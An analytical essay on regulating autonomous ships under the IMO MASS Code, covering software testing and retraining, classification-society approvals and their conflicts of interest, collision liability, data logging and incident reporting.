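Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the MEGURI consortium, explains in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that the system is not meant to run around the clock without human intervention. People stay aboard and can step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable. This makes the project safer, but it also means tests must show that the software detects when it is approaching its limits early enough for someone to respond. Testers should therefore push it past those limits on purpose and record when it alerts the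 crew.

Kuwahara, a former seafarer, also argues that human lookouts have clear limits at night and that eyesight and concentration decline with age. He adds that about 80% of marine accidents are said to result from human error. He is right that comparing software with a perfect officer would be unfair. The best approach is to show working officers and the software the same night scenes and compare how many boats each finds and how soon. Accident percentages can't replace this comparison because they leave out the accidents that people prevented.

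The comparison is needed before owners cut crews. On a typical Japanese coastal cargo ship, six people stand navigational watches, two at a time. Kuwahara suggests that the system could replace one of the two watchkeepers, leaving three people, each standing watch alone. An officer alone on watch would have no colleague to notice a boat that both the officer and the software had missed.

NYK says that developers rely on simulation because full-scale prototypes of ships are much harder to build and test than prototypes of cars. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test, but not instead of one. A tester can use an unmanned dummy boat for some encounters that are too dangerous to stage with people. The tester can also run some ordinary encounters both at sea and in the simulator. If the ship turns later at sea than it did in the simulator, the simulator's results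 for the dangerous encounters are also too optimistic.

Polaris Shipping intends to use operating data to define "the boundary between human and automated operations" for its unmanned bridge, according to MarineLink. This is a good approach if the data cover difficult conditions as well as easy ones. If officers always take over in bad weather, the records will show how the officers handled it but not how the software would have.

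### What the Code requires of software

The Code makes the verification and validation plan part of preliminary design approval, before the main tests begin. The plan should cover high-risk functions, the system's reactions to faults, its fail-safe modes and fallback states, and inputs that are incorrect or arrive in an unexpected order or at an unexpected time. For example, a tester could delay the radar data by 20 seconds. If the ship and another vessel were closing at 20 knots, the other vessel would be about 200 metres nearer than the delayed data showed. The software should detect the delay, or at least keep enough distance that the delay doesn't matter.

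Testing should proceed from simulation and single components to whole systems, and the tests should not create new hazards. The Code also suggests that the administration and any independent verifier review progress regularly. These reviews are a good time to check whether the developer has dropped any of the harder tests without saying so.

The Code never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. It is meant to be technology-neutral, and its chapter on software applies equally to a learned detector and an ordinary program that opens a valve. A footnote in the chapter lists general quality standards for software, functional safety and navigation equipment, but none specific to machine learning. The chapter's principles do include explainability, transparent data sources and the prevention of unintended bias, which are common in guidance on AI. A flag administration can test a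 learned system against most of the chapter's principles if it first decides how to measure them.

Software should have an explicit operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to work. For a detector, this could include a minimum visibility, a range of distances and the types of vessel it has to find. The tester can then check whether the system gives a warning when fog reduces visibility below the minimum, or only reports that there are no vessels.

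**Robustness** means performing consistently in different conditions. The tester can film the same boat in sunlight, rain and darkness, or put salt spray on one lens, and measure how much the harder conditions delay detection. The administration has to decide how much delay is acceptable, since the Code gives no threshold.

Explainability is the hardest principle to apply. Software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes". A route planner can come close to this by recording which ship it was avoiding, the predicted closest distance and the rule it applied. The 2025 review describes a system that turns distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid", with a level of confidence. A tester can check the explanation for a turn by rerunning the encounter without the ship that supposedly caused it. If the software still makes the turn, the explanation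 was wrong or incomplete.

A learned detector can't produce a comparable reason for missing a boat, because its output depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Read literally, the Code might therefore rule out most modern detectors. But it also says that explainability should give the relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, methods and data sources. A developer can meet this by documenting what the training images contain, what they lack and which boats the detector tends to miss. Administrations should accept this less strict reading for detectors, but insist on recorded reasons for manoeuvres.

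**Unintended bias** gets only one sentence and is not defined. At sea, the most dangerous form is probably a detector that finds large steel ships better than small wooden boats because it has seen more of them. Suppose it misses 2% of ships and 20% of kayaks, and kayaks make up 1% of the test set. The overall miss rate is still only 2.2%, so the administration should set a separate limit for each type of vessel. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of kayaks, a tester needs about 300 independent kayak encounters without a miss, which a short trial with one kayak will not provide.

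### Retraining after approval

Developers should retrain a detector as ships send back new images, because the first version will have faults. But retraining can also make the detector worse at something it used to do well. For example, a version trained on more images of fog might miss 5% of boats in fog instead of 10%, but 4% of small boats at night instead of 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the ship's route.

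The Code's triggers for a new risk assessment or an extra survey don't quite cover retraining. A retrained detector can detect less than the old one even if it runs without crashing, connects to the same equipment and leaves the concept of operations unchanged. An administration still has grounds to demand new tests, because the Code's examples of changes that call for a survey are not exhaustive and its software chapter calls for testing throughout a system's life. The binding version should list changes in performance as a trigger.

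Repeating the whole approval process for every update would discourage owners from fixing known faults. It would be better to agree on a standard set of tests in advance. An independent tester should keep the test images and encounters secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the software to pass. The new version would have to do at least as well as the old one for each type of vessel and weather, unless the administration consented to a drop. The tester should regularly add new cases, including every boat that the system has missed in service.

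The new version should then run alongside the old one at sea for several weeks without controlling the ship. Reviewers can look at each case where the two disagree, such as a boat that only one reported. This won't reveal boats that both missed, so an officer or another sensor has to provide an independent check.

Software that steers or keeps watch should not continue learning on board, because after a month at sea it would no longer be the software that was tested. Developers can instead retrain it ashore with data the ships collect. The owner should install each approved update on one ship before the rest of the fleet and keep the previous version on board, so that the crew or a remote operator can restore it if the new one starts failing to detect boats.

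## Classification-society rules and what their approval shows

A flag administration that can't test retrained software itself will probably ask a classification society to do it. Several societies wrote standards for autonomous ships years before the MASS Code existed, and suppliers often announce that a society has "approved" their system. Approval can mean anything from a review of an early design to tests on a finished ship, followed by annual surveys.

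### Rules, guidelines and kinds of approval

A class rule is a standard that a ship must meet to get or keep its class, which is the society's confirmation that the ship is technically sound. A guideline usually offers advice, or criteria for something optional. The two can look very similar. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) was called a "Guide" until ABS reissued it as "Requirements" in July 2022. It is now mandatory for ABS-classed vessels with a permanently installed autonomous or remote-control function.

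A notation is a code that a classification society adds to a ship's class to show that the ship meets a specific set of rules. For example, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) notation AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) describes a ship whose software navigates while operators on board and ashore each check it at set intervals. To keep the notation, the owner must pass surveys, record software changes and send modifications to ABS for review.

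Type approval covers a product that a manufacturer can make repeatedly to the same design. A type-approved camera system can still miss boats if the shipyard mounts it behind a crane.

Approval in principle is the earliest stage of approval. ABS gives it to a new concept that complies with the intent of its rules, even if the design is unfinished, and attaches a list of conditions the final design must meet.

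| Term | What the society has examined | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | No particular ship | Whether anyone follows it |
| Class rule | No particular ship | Whether a given ship complies |
| Approval in principle | An early design | Whether the finished system works |
| Type approval | A product | How it performs on a given ship |
| Notation | A ship's documents, tests and installation, with repeat surveys | How it performs in conditions nobody tested |

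Announcements often make early stages of approval sound like late ones. Bureau Veritas gave an approval in principle to GAMA, autonomy software from Greenroom Robotics. According to the announcement carried by Marine Link, this will bring faster flag-state approval and "a clear pathway to full certification", but the approval rests on a design-level assessment within a defined scope. It is therefore evidence that the design principles fit Bureau Veritas' guidelines, but not that the software can avoid a collision.

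*Autonomous shipping*, by the law firm HFW, reports two very different approvals. Lloyd's Register granted approval in principle to the design of a ship called ZULU MASS in December 2022, whereas Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency approved an actual vessel, the survey craft Fugro Vaquita, to operate fully remotely.

Full class is a stronger result than a type approval or an approval in principle, because surveyors keep returning to inspect a classed vessel. ABS classed the Saildrone Surveyor, a 20-metre uncrewed craft that maps the deep ocean, according to The Maritime Executive's *ABS Issues Certificate for World’s Largest Classed Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2025). Saildrone's announcement, in Workboat365's *Saildrone Surveyor Deep-water Achieves Full ABS Classification*, contrasts full class with the certificates and interim approvals that other craft have received. The difference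 is real, though Saildrone has a commercial reason to stress it.

### How the main documents compare

DNV's 2018 guideline, DNV-CG-0264, describes how to assess a new concept. Its notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS), available since January 2025, add requirements for what the ship must be able to do. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the assessment process is deliberately broad because fixed requirements can't cover every new design.

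Lloyd's Register distinguishes unmanned ships from automated ones. Its Unmanned Marine Systems Code deals with the absence of people, and a separate procedure covers autonomous and remotely controlled systems. A Lloyd's Register specialist points out in Palau International Ship Registry's *The Future of Autonomous Shipping* that a ship can have a full crew and still navigate by itself.

| | ABS | DNV | Lloyd's Register |
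|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Requirements, October 2024 | Guideline (2018) and AROS notations (2025) | Unmanned Marine Systems Code, 2017 |
| Scope | Autonomous and remote functions on ships and offshore units | Navigation, engineering, safety and operational functions, including the remote centre | Unmanned craft on or below the surface, with their shore controls |
| Autonomy levels | Smart, semi-autonomous, autonomous | Remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy, full autonomy | Described in each craft's concept of operations |
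| Risk method | Consequence of failure combined with level of supervision | Separate assessments of the whole concept and of critical systems | Each component rated for novelty and consequence of failure |
| Testing | Simulation, physical tests or both, depending on risk | Verification of critical systems; optional safety review of pilot trials | Design review, surveys and sea trials, in proportion to risk |
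| Cyber | UR E26 and E27, adapted for small and older vessels | UR E26 and E27 on the ships they cover | No main chapter of its own |
| Human oversight | An operator can take back control at all times | An operator can override supervised autonomy | Operator competence is outside the code |

Bureau Veritas' *Rules for classification, Rule Notes and Guidance Notes* lists the October 2019 edition of the society's guidelines for autonomous shipping, NI641, as current. That edition is more than six years older than the MASS Code. The society's rules for unmanned surface vessels date from July 2022, and its guidance on machine learning dates from October 2025. An owner who is told that a system meets "Bureau Veritas' rules for autonomous ships" should ask which of these documents it meets.

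ClassNK's *Guidelines for Automated/Autonomous Operation on ships* (2020) cover design, installation and maintenance in service. In an older ABB interview, *Preparing for autonomy*, the Japanese society acknowledged that many items in the guidelines were abstract and that its main challenge was to develop a concrete way of evaluating systems. These problems also apply to at least one other society.

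### Differences that matter to a buyer

Classification societies differ on which products they call autonomous. DNV places a camera system that only advises the officer under decision support, one of its AROS categories, while ABS would call the system "smart" and give it a different notation. People may therefore still make every decision on a ship reported to have an "autonomous-ship notation".

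ABS's risk ratings depend heavily on supervision. In ABS's example, navigation is in the most serious category because a failure could immediately endanger the ship. But ABS rates the function as low risk if an operator on board continuously supervises the navigation software, and as medium risk if the operator checks it at intervals or only when the system alerts them. If nobody on board supervises it, the rating is high, even if someone ashore is watching closely.

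The rating determines how much evidence the owner has to produce. Critical software in a low-risk function needs either simulation or physical testing, while in medium-risk and high-risk functions it needs both. Those functions also have to meet a stricter software standard, and their networks must keep critical tasks running after a single failure.

This method is weak because it assumes the supervisor will notice mistakes, which Royal Majesty's officers failed to do. If the ship had used autonomous navigation software under the same watch, it could have qualified for the low rating. A flag administration should ask for both kinds of test whenever a navigation failure could put a ship aground, even if an officer is watching.

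The medium rating is also too broad, because it covers both an officer who checks the screen regularly and one who waits for a call. The officer who waits for a call needs a much earlier warning. ABS requires someone at the operator station during "designated periods of operation", so the effect of this rule depends largely on which periods the owner designates.

ABS states more clearly than the MASS Code that every operator station must show which system currently controls the function. With that display, an officer in the situation faced aboard HMNZS Manawanui could see that the autopilot was still steering.

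Unlike the Code, ABS also sets specific requirements for machine learning. The developer has to document where the data came from, how good it is, how the model was trained and when it will need retraining. The test data must be independent of the training data but have similar statistical properties. This should expose software that has only memorised its training images, but it won't expose a detector that works on one coast and fails on another, because both sets of images could come from the same place. The administration should add a test with images from the ship's intended route.

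Lloyd's Register took a stricter position a few years ago. James, Chaplow and Palmer (2022) wrote in *Safety of Autonomous Shipping* that machine learning could not be used in safety-critical systems because the society had no formal process for verifying it. That may have changed, since methods for assessing such software have developed quickly.

Approval under ABS's requirements or the Lloyd's Register code does not certify the people who operate the ship. ABS leaves remote operators' training and qualifications to the flag administration, so a ship can hold a notation for remote navigation without the society having judged whether its operators are competent.

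Schuler (2026), in *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*, reported on 2 December that ABS's newest requirements apply to unmanned vessels below 500 gross tons. They cover structure, machinery, autonomous functions and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of craft under 24 metres can choose independent certification instead of class. The MASS Code is mainly for larger cargo ships, but under ABS's 2024 requirements, fully unmanned vessels are still considered case by case. An owner who wants to operate a 5,000-ton ship without a crew therefore has an IMO code to follow but no standard ABS route to class.

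### How class rules fit the MASS Code

The MASS Code sets goals, and a society's rules can turn them into requirements a surveyor can check. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis describes DNV's standards as tools for showing how a particular ship meets the Code. Flag states and the societies they authorise will still decide case by case.

The Code calls for an "adequate" connection to shore. ABS adds that, for medium-risk and high-risk functions, critical tasks must continue when the network is intermittent. But it requires only that delay be sufficient for the function, which gives the surveyor no figure to check. By contrast, the Bureau Veritas guideline used in the Emden trial sets limits in milliseconds.

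A notation also doesn't prove that a ship complies with the Code. The ABS and DNV documents in the table were published before the IMO adopted the Code, and ABS still refers owners to the IMO's 2019 interim guidelines for trials. The owner should list each provision of the Code beside the class requirement that covers it, with the evidence for both. Any provision without a matching class requirement needs separate work.

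The largest gap is the lack of common performance measures. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, list quantitative performance measures, standard tests and clearer competence standards for remote operators as unsolved problems. Kei also says there is no common benchmark for autonomous navigation systems. The societies deserve credit for admitting this, but two ships with equivalent-sounding notations may therefore have passed very different tests.

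DNV's AROS framework allows designers to reuse technology that has already been qualified. This saves money and avoids repeating work, but test results from one ship may not hold on another. DNV should list which of the original tests still apply to the new ship and repeat the others.

### An approval from start to finish

James and colleagues describe how Lloyd's Register certified several unmanned craft under its code. The craft were used for surveying, underwater positioning, environmental monitoring and tests of autonomy, and most were under remote control or constant supervision. James and colleagues combine several projects instead of following one vessel, but they are unusually frank about what went wrong.

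Submission begins with a concept of operations, and a surprising number of projects did not have a clear one. Lloyd's Register held workshops with its clients to write it, which sometimes reduced the work that followed. For example, a small, slow craft that people can quickly recover may not need the same proof of reliable steering as a fast one.

The engineers then divide the craft into components and rate each one red, amber or green for the technology's maturity, its readiness for service and how well it fits with the other parts. A red component needs a risk assessment and may need testing or a new design. They also assess how a failure would affect people aboard and nearby, the environment, and the craft's survival and ability to do its job.

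The answers determine who checks the component. Some components need only a review by their maker, while others need one by the customer or an independent body. A certified craft can therefore contain parts that only their maker has reviewed. This is reasonable for a cabin light but not for the software that detects other vessels. James and colleagues admit that the process can be subjective and has led to "interesting discussions with regulators".

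**Testing** follows a verification plan, which can include design reviews, component certificates, surveys during construction and installation, and sea trials. The reviews found several recurring problems:

- Some designers had duplicated their hardware and software, so the same fault could disable both copies.
- Developers had often tested software only in good weather with sensors that worked well.
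- Some collision-avoidance software had been written without enough advice from skilled navigators.
- Control software sometimes aimed for a constant speed instead of constant engine revolutions, which made the engine continually speed up and slow down.

Documentation was also weak. Developers had changed their software so often that they could no longer explain the basis of the design, and some had to write its specification afterwards. Lloyd's Register used operating logs, parts lists and operators' manuals to supply missing information. A specification written after the software is weaker evidence than one written before, because its author already knows what the software does and may describe its faults as intended behaviour.

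Certification confirms that the craft complies with the Lloyd's Register code. An annex lists the main standards and evidence and includes the concept of operations, which sets the operating limits. A separate team within Lloyd's Register reviews the case. The certificate does not cover operator training, environmental protection or any equipment the craft carries specifically for its mission.

Conditions can restrict where or how a craft with novel technology operates, or require the owner to record how it performs in service. In most of these cases, safety depended on an independent emergency stop or a second way of controlling the craft. The certificates are therefore good evidence that someone could stop the craft, but weak evidence that its software would make safe decisions alone. A cargo ship in a storm can't rely on an emergency stop in the same way.

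The operator also has to behave as the designer assumed. If the safety argument depends on someone pressing the stop button within ten seconds, the owner has to show that the operators can do this on an ordinary night shift. James and colleagues call this transfer of remaining risk to the operator "particularly important", and it can easily go unchecked when the supplier, classification society and owner each check only their own part.

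### Can a society judge its own customers?

The main objection to relying on these approvals is that the owner, shipyard or supplier usually pays for them and can often take its business elsewhere. Societies compete openly for this work, and DNV calls its autonomy team "the best choice to approve and follow-up autoremote vessels". ABS's mission statement includes both the public interest and the needs of its members and clients, according to Komar (2026), in *ABS Update*. These usually coincide because clients also need safe ships, but they conflict when an expensive project is late and the last test goes badly.

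Competition between classification societies matters more when there is no common benchmark. Suppose one society requires 300 kayak encounters without a miss, which shows a miss rate below about 1%, and another requires 100, which shows only that the rate is below about 3%. A supplier can run two-thirds fewer trials by choosing the second society, and a system approved by either one will be called "class approved".

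Classification societies also help develop what they later assess. MarineLink reported that ABS is one of four parties that "will jointly develop" the Polaris project's unmanned-bridge concept. ABS will also review the concept independently, and the parties will then refine it together. Bureau Veritas signed a memorandum of understanding with Greenroom Robotics in 2024, before approving GAMA in principle. DNV describes itself as a third-party verifier that supports both the flag administrations and the companies seeking their approval.

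A classification society that is involved early can find a missing backup on a drawing, which saves the owner from rebuilding a finished ship. The workshops at Lloyd's Register also gave some projects their first clear operating limits. But early involvement is risky when engineers suggest a solution and later have to decide whether it is good enough. The ABS staff who help refine the unmanned bridge should not approve a ship that uses it.

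The same societies also influence the rules. Members of DNV's approval team advise flag states in the IMO's discussions of autonomous ships, and the societies' international association, IACS, gave technical advice on the MASS Code. Lloyd's Register wrote a report on regulating autonomous ships with the shipowner Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, according to Maritimes.gr's *Regulatory framework essential for accelerated uptake of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Technical rules need input from the people who know most about the technology, but a flag administration that takes its advice, its rules and its survey reports from one society has no independent view of any of them.

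### Do the safeguards work?

Flag-state oversight is the formal answer to this objection. IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) governs the classification societies that act for flag states. It gives those states an international standard for assessing and authorising the societies, as *Resolutions Adopted by the 92nd Session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2013), from Singapore's maritime authority (MPA), explains. A state can also keep some decisions for itself. For example, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* instructs the service's own officers how to evaluate such operations.

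A state can oversee a classification society's work only if it can understand that work. Britain has made Lloyd's Register the first body authorised to certify remotely operated and unmanned vessels under 24 metres, according to India Seatrade News' *Lloyd’s Register becomes first certifying authority to approve unmanned vessels* (2026). Britain's large maritime agency could repeat some of the society's tests, but a small registry could do little more than check the paperwork.

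Audits have a similar limit. An auditor can confirm that surveyors were qualified, followed the society's procedure and kept records. But if the procedure doesn't require a test in fog, the auditor can find no faults even if the detector fails in fog. Audit teams for autonomy work should include someone who can repeat a sample of the technical assessments.

Joint requirements are the most convincing safeguard, because a society can't attract clients by offering less than the agreed minimum. IACS showed with UR E26 and E27 that societies can agree on such requirements, and ABS has built both into its autonomy requirements. There is no equally detailed joint minimum for detecting boats or choosing a manoeuvre, where a supplier would gain most from picking the least demanding society. IACS should start with a shared set of test encounters and a common way of reporting the results.

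Reputation gives classification societies a reason to refuse bad work, since few owners or insurers would trust a society whose approved ships kept running aground. There is some evidence that their engineers do object to bad work. Lloyd's Register rejected machine learning in safety-critical systems when accepting it might have won business, and its staff published a list of their clients' mistakes. However, this evidence comes from the society itself, and James and colleagues do not say how many craft failed to get a certificate.

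Reputation is also a slow check on classification societies. A weak approval may not lead to an accident for years, especially while few autonomous ships are in service, and by then the supplier may have sold the same system to dozens of owners. Societies could provide earlier evidence by publishing how many applications they refused, restricted or sent back for changes.

For the first ships of a new kind, the flag administration should choose the reviewer itself, such as a second society or a team with no part in the design, and charge the owner. This would cost more and could cause delays, because few people have the necessary expertise. It would still be worthwhile for a large ship with no crew on the bridge. The administration could drop the second review once several similar ships have a service record.

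## Responsibility, records and incident reporting

Even a fully certified automated ship can collide with another ship. Deciding who answers for the collision requires separating operational responsibility, legal liability and technical accountability, which people often treat as one thing. Operational responsibility is the duty to keep the ship safe while it is under way. Legal liability is the obligation to pay for damage or face punishment afterwards. Technical accountability means being able to explain what the software did and correct it.

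The IMO Code is clearest about operational responsibility. The master is responsible for operating the ship safely at all times, whatever the mode of operation. Anyone who develops, deploys or operates the software should have arrangements for audit and oversight, and investigators should be able to trace the software back to them. But the Code does not allocate liability, as Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) points out.

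### A turn that nobody stopped

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody aboard is about to pass safely behind a crewed coaster. Its software loses track of the coaster and turns the ship towards it. An alert reaches the remote master 20 seconds after the turn begins, but the master does not override the software. The coaster's officer is slow to react. The ships collide 90 seconds after the turn begins. Nobody is hurt, but the automated ship has $2 million of damage and the coaster $6 million.

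| Party | Part in the collision | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Remote master | Did not override the software | Responsible for the ship; personal fault depends on whether there was time to act |
| Shipowner | Put the ship into service | First target for a damages claim, usually with a cap on the total |
| Remote-operation company | Ran the centre and employed the master | May owe the owner money under their contract; others may sue it too |
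| Software maker | Supplied the software that turned the ship | Has to explain the turn; may face a product-liability claim |
| Classification society | Surveyed the ship and its systems | Answers to the flag state for its surveys; other claims depend on contracts and national law |
| Flag state | Approved the ship and the centre | Has to oversee both; seldom an easy target for damages |

The owner's liability is the best understood, because most countries' collision rules follow or resemble a 1910 convention based on fault. A sub-group of CMI, the international association of maritime lawyers, applied that convention to automated ships and concluded that even a fully autonomous ship is a "vessel" (CMI, 2025). The convention refers to the fault of the vessel, not of a person, so a court could find fault without identifying a careless individual. The owner therefore could not escape liability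 simply because no human ordered the manoeuvre.

The extent of an owner's liability for mistakes by a remote operations centre or a software supplier is less certain. Claimants can also sue those companies directly, though CMI notes that such claims are rare, possibly because they are hard to win. An international convention lets shipowners cap their total liability, but the cap does not protect manufacturers. A software maker could therefore owe more than the shipowner for the same accident.

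Under the Code, a remote-operation centre can work within the shipowner's safety-management system, or a separate remote-operation company can set up its own. A separate company needs a document of compliance, and each of its centres needs a management certificate. The centre's certificate for each ship should set out how the two systems work together and name the person who can withdraw a faulty software version. Otherwise, the owner and the company may each expect the other to do it. These documents are evidence of organised management, but they do not transfer liability from the owner to the company.

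Flag-state oversight is hardest when the centre is abroad. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records one delegation's view that a centre, unlike a ship, can't count as an extension of the flag state's territory. The IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the flag state and the host state would need an arrangement. The working group saw no need to take the matter further, so each flag state has to negotiate its own access. It should do this before it certifies the centre, because the servers may overwrite evidence while an investigator waits for permission.

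### The law that already applies

Article 94 of UNCLOS, the law-of-the-sea convention, requires flag states to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers, but it does not expressly require the master to be aboard. Under Rule 2 of COLREG, nothing in the rules excuses a vessel, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the precautions of ordinary seamanship. Neither text mentions software makers or remote-operation companies.

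The joint working group agreed that a master can delegate some tasks but not the overriding responsibility for the ship. A remote master can therefore leave collision avoidance to software, but still has to judge whether the software suits the traffic and weather.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between defining autonomy as control without human intervention and requiring human oversight. Working from the draft text, she also asks whether an autonomous ship's spill would count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea. That definition seems a weak reason to exempt such spills, because people decide to send the ship to sea and a human master remains responsible for it. The contradiction over human oversight is more serious, because it leaves the master responsible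 for actions that the software is designed to take alone.

The Legal Committee has made little progress on these questions. Its 2021 review of treaties left out UNCLOS, which is not an IMO convention, but acknowledged that autonomous ships must operate within it, according to a presentation by Davenport (2023). The committee later agreed to align its road map with the safety committee's dates, according to the *Report from IMO’s Legal Committee (LEG 112)* by IUMI, the marine insurers' association. In April 2026 it adopted a revised road map but rejected a working group for its next session as premature because the voluntary Code was unfinished, according to LISCR's *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026). The safety committee finished the Code five weeks later, so that reason for waiting no longer applies.

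### Strict liability or fault?

Under strict liability, the automated ship's owner would pay for the damage even if nobody proved fault. At the safety committee's May session, one state wanted the Code's preamble to mention possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, according to the IMO report. The choice between strict and fault-based liability matters most when nobody can establish the cause. The table shows what the automated ship's owner would pay the coaster's owner, after subtracting anything owed in return and ignoring liability caps.

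| Court's finding | Net payment |
|---|---|
| Automated ship 75% at fault, coaster 25% | $4 million |
| Both at fault, in shares nobody can establish | $2 million |
| Cause unknown, fault-based rules | Nothing |
| Cause unknown, strict liability on the automated ship | $6 million |

Supporters of strict liability argue that whoever chooses to run such a ship takes the risk and should pay for it. Similarly, the convention on international road haulage already prevents hauliers from avoiding liability by blaming a defective truck. Fault also assumes that someone could have acted differently, so the coaster's owner might get nothing if no one could have found the software error. An article on Legal Wires proposes strict liability for fully autonomous ships, with all claims directed at one party and the existing caps kept.

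The lawyers at CMI raised good objections to strict liability. It could make the automated ship's owner pay for a collision the other ship caused, although reducing liability for the other ship's fault would soften this. It could punish owners who bought the technology to reduce risk, or because they could not recruit seafarers. It would also conflict with the 1910 convention, which rules out even a legal presumption that the automated ship was at fault. A court can still infer fault from the facts, for example when a ship makes a bizarre turn in clear weather.

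"Higher autonomy" would also be hard to define in law, now that the Code has dropped the four degrees of autonomy. The invented ship might have had an officer on watch an hour earlier. CMI gives the example of an ordinary ship that sails on autopilot without a lookout as long as its radar shows nothing within five nautical miles. A collision while the ship had no lookout would raise most of the same questions, and many ships already have the technology to sail this way.

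The fault-based rules for damage between ships are worth keeping for now, provided that courts treat poor preparation as a fault. CMI's participants asked why an owner should answer for a failed satellite link, and one view was that such failures could cause a large share of these collisions. But a lost link is foreseeable, and the Code expects the ship to have a fallback. If the ship had no working fallback, the owner was at fault even if the satellite company caused the outage. CMI suggests courts may look to the Code to decide what a reasonable automated ship would do, which could give the voluntary text some legal force before 2032.

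Strict liability makes more sense when the people harmed had no part in creating the risk. Shipowners are already strictly liable for oil pollution, with limited defences. The 1910 convention does not cover collisions with bridges and other fixed structures, so a state could introduce strict liability for such collisions without breaching it. Extending strict liability to injured fishing crews would require amending the convention, because it covers people aboard the other vessel. The amendment would be worth making, since an injured crew member cannot realistically prove a fault in someone else's software.

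### Can a master answer for a decision they couldn't stop?

In the hypothetical collision, the master had 70 seconds between the alert and the impact. If understanding the situation takes two minutes, even a competent master could not have prevented the collision. Blaming the master would punish the wrong person without fixing the software or the late alert.

There is a good case for giving the master operational responsibility, because someone must be in charge and a master who could excuse every automated decision would have little reason to pay attention. But this doesn't justify blaming the master automatically. CMI's participants pointed out that someone is at fault only if they could have acted differently. The master can reasonably be held responsible for approving the route, agreeing to oversee too many ships, ignoring an earlier warning or leaving the software on in unsuitable traffic.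 The owner and the software maker should be held responsible for alerts that come too late for anyone to act on.

The approval documents should state how much warning the master needs. If the master received less, investigators should examine the system's design first. The Code preserves the master's "overriding authority" in the company's safety-management system, and this should include the power to switch off the autonomous mode or slow the ship without asking the commercial team. Criminal law varies between countries, so these measures can't guarantee that a prosecutor will see the case the same way.

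### What the logs have to show

With nobody aboard to interview, cases will often depend on the records. Hill Dickinson explains that data and audit trails will overtake interviews with the master and crew as evidence. The owner can't be the only one to control the records because, as the table of payments shows, the owner might pay nothing instead of $4 million if the logs disappear and the cause stays unknown.

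The Code calls for data detailed enough to reconstruct all of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The owner should keep the data for a set period of at least 30 days and give it to the flag administration and accident investigators on request. Data on board needs to be protected during an accident, and the centre's storage needs to be tamper-proof. The SOLAS rule on voyage data recorders should apply to all ships under the Code, though it is unclear whether this includes cargo ships below 3,000 gross tons, which SOLAS exempts.

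The Code does not list the data that make a record complete. To reconstruct the turn, investigators would need at least:

- what each sensor detected, and when the software lost track of the coaster;
- the manoeuvres the software considered, and its reason for choosing this one;
- the exact software version, with a copy that investigators can run again;
- every alert, acknowledgement and change of control;
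- what the master's screen showed, and how many other ships the master was supervising.

The ship's clock and the centre's clock also have to agree. A ship usually gets its time from satellites, and spoofing can falsify it. If the ship's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the centre's, comparing the two logs without correcting for the difference would make the alert seem to have arrived ten seconds before the turn began. The system should regularly record the difference between the clocks.

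The other ship's owner has no right under the Code to see these records. CMI's participants suggested rules on disclosing documents after collisions involving AI, and agreed that investigators need explainable AI to divide the fault fairly. As a practical first step, the owner holding the records could send a sealed copy to an independent body after any accident.

### Is 30 days long enough?

A 30-day log is probably enough for a collision, because people know about it at once and can stop the system from deleting data. A cyber intrusion may stay hidden for longer. If an attacker enters on 1 March and the owner finds out on 15 April, the log goes back only to 16 March. It could show what the attacker did recently but not how they got in.

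Investigations are slow too. In early December, it was still unproven who was behind the tanker incidents of August 2026. No good public figures exist on how long intruders stay undetected in ships' systems, so any limit on how long to keep records is partly a guess. A year would be a sensible minimum for records of logins, network connections, software updates and changes to settings.

Storage cost is a fair reason to delete video, but not these records. Four cameras that each produce 5 megabits per second fill about 6.5 terabytes in 30 days and 79 terabytes in a year, while a decision log of 10 kilobytes per second would fill about 0.3 terabytes in a year. The owner could delete routine video after 30 days but keep video recorded around every alert, override and fallback. The Code's 30 days is a minimum, so a flag administration can already require this longer retention.

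### Who has to report what

Logs help other owners only if someone reports the incident. Under the Code, records are available on request, but its chapters contain no separate duty to report a dangerous manoeuvre or a failed takeover. Existing schemes cover part of this gap.

| Scheme | What it counts | Who reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO's casualty-investigation code | Mainly deaths, lost ships and severe pollution; lesser cases are largely optional | Flag and other investigating states, to the IMO | Basic facts and many investigation reports |
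| ISM, the safety-management code | Accidents, hazardous situations and breaches of procedure | Crew, to their own company | Usually nothing |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Significant cyber incidents at the companies it covers | The company, with a first warning within 24 hours | Usually nothing |
| US port-security rules | Actual or threatened cyber incidents endangering ships or ports | Whoever has the evidence, to the FBI, the cyber agency CISA and the Coast Guard | Occasional alerts |
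| CHIRP | Hazards and near misses | Anyone who volunteers | Anonymous accounts |
| Maritime Cyber Attack Database, run by a Dutch university | Cyber incidents in public sources | Nobody; researchers collect them | The cases themselves |

An international investigation of the invented collision might be optional because nobody died, and the cyber rules might not apply because nobody attacked the ship. The owner would have to record the collision internally, but other owners using the same software might never hear about it.

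These totals can't be added together or compared. One scheme might count a ransomware attack on the office software of 1,000 ships as a single incident, while another might count each affected customer separately. A database built from news reports will also contain more attacks on large companies than on small ones.

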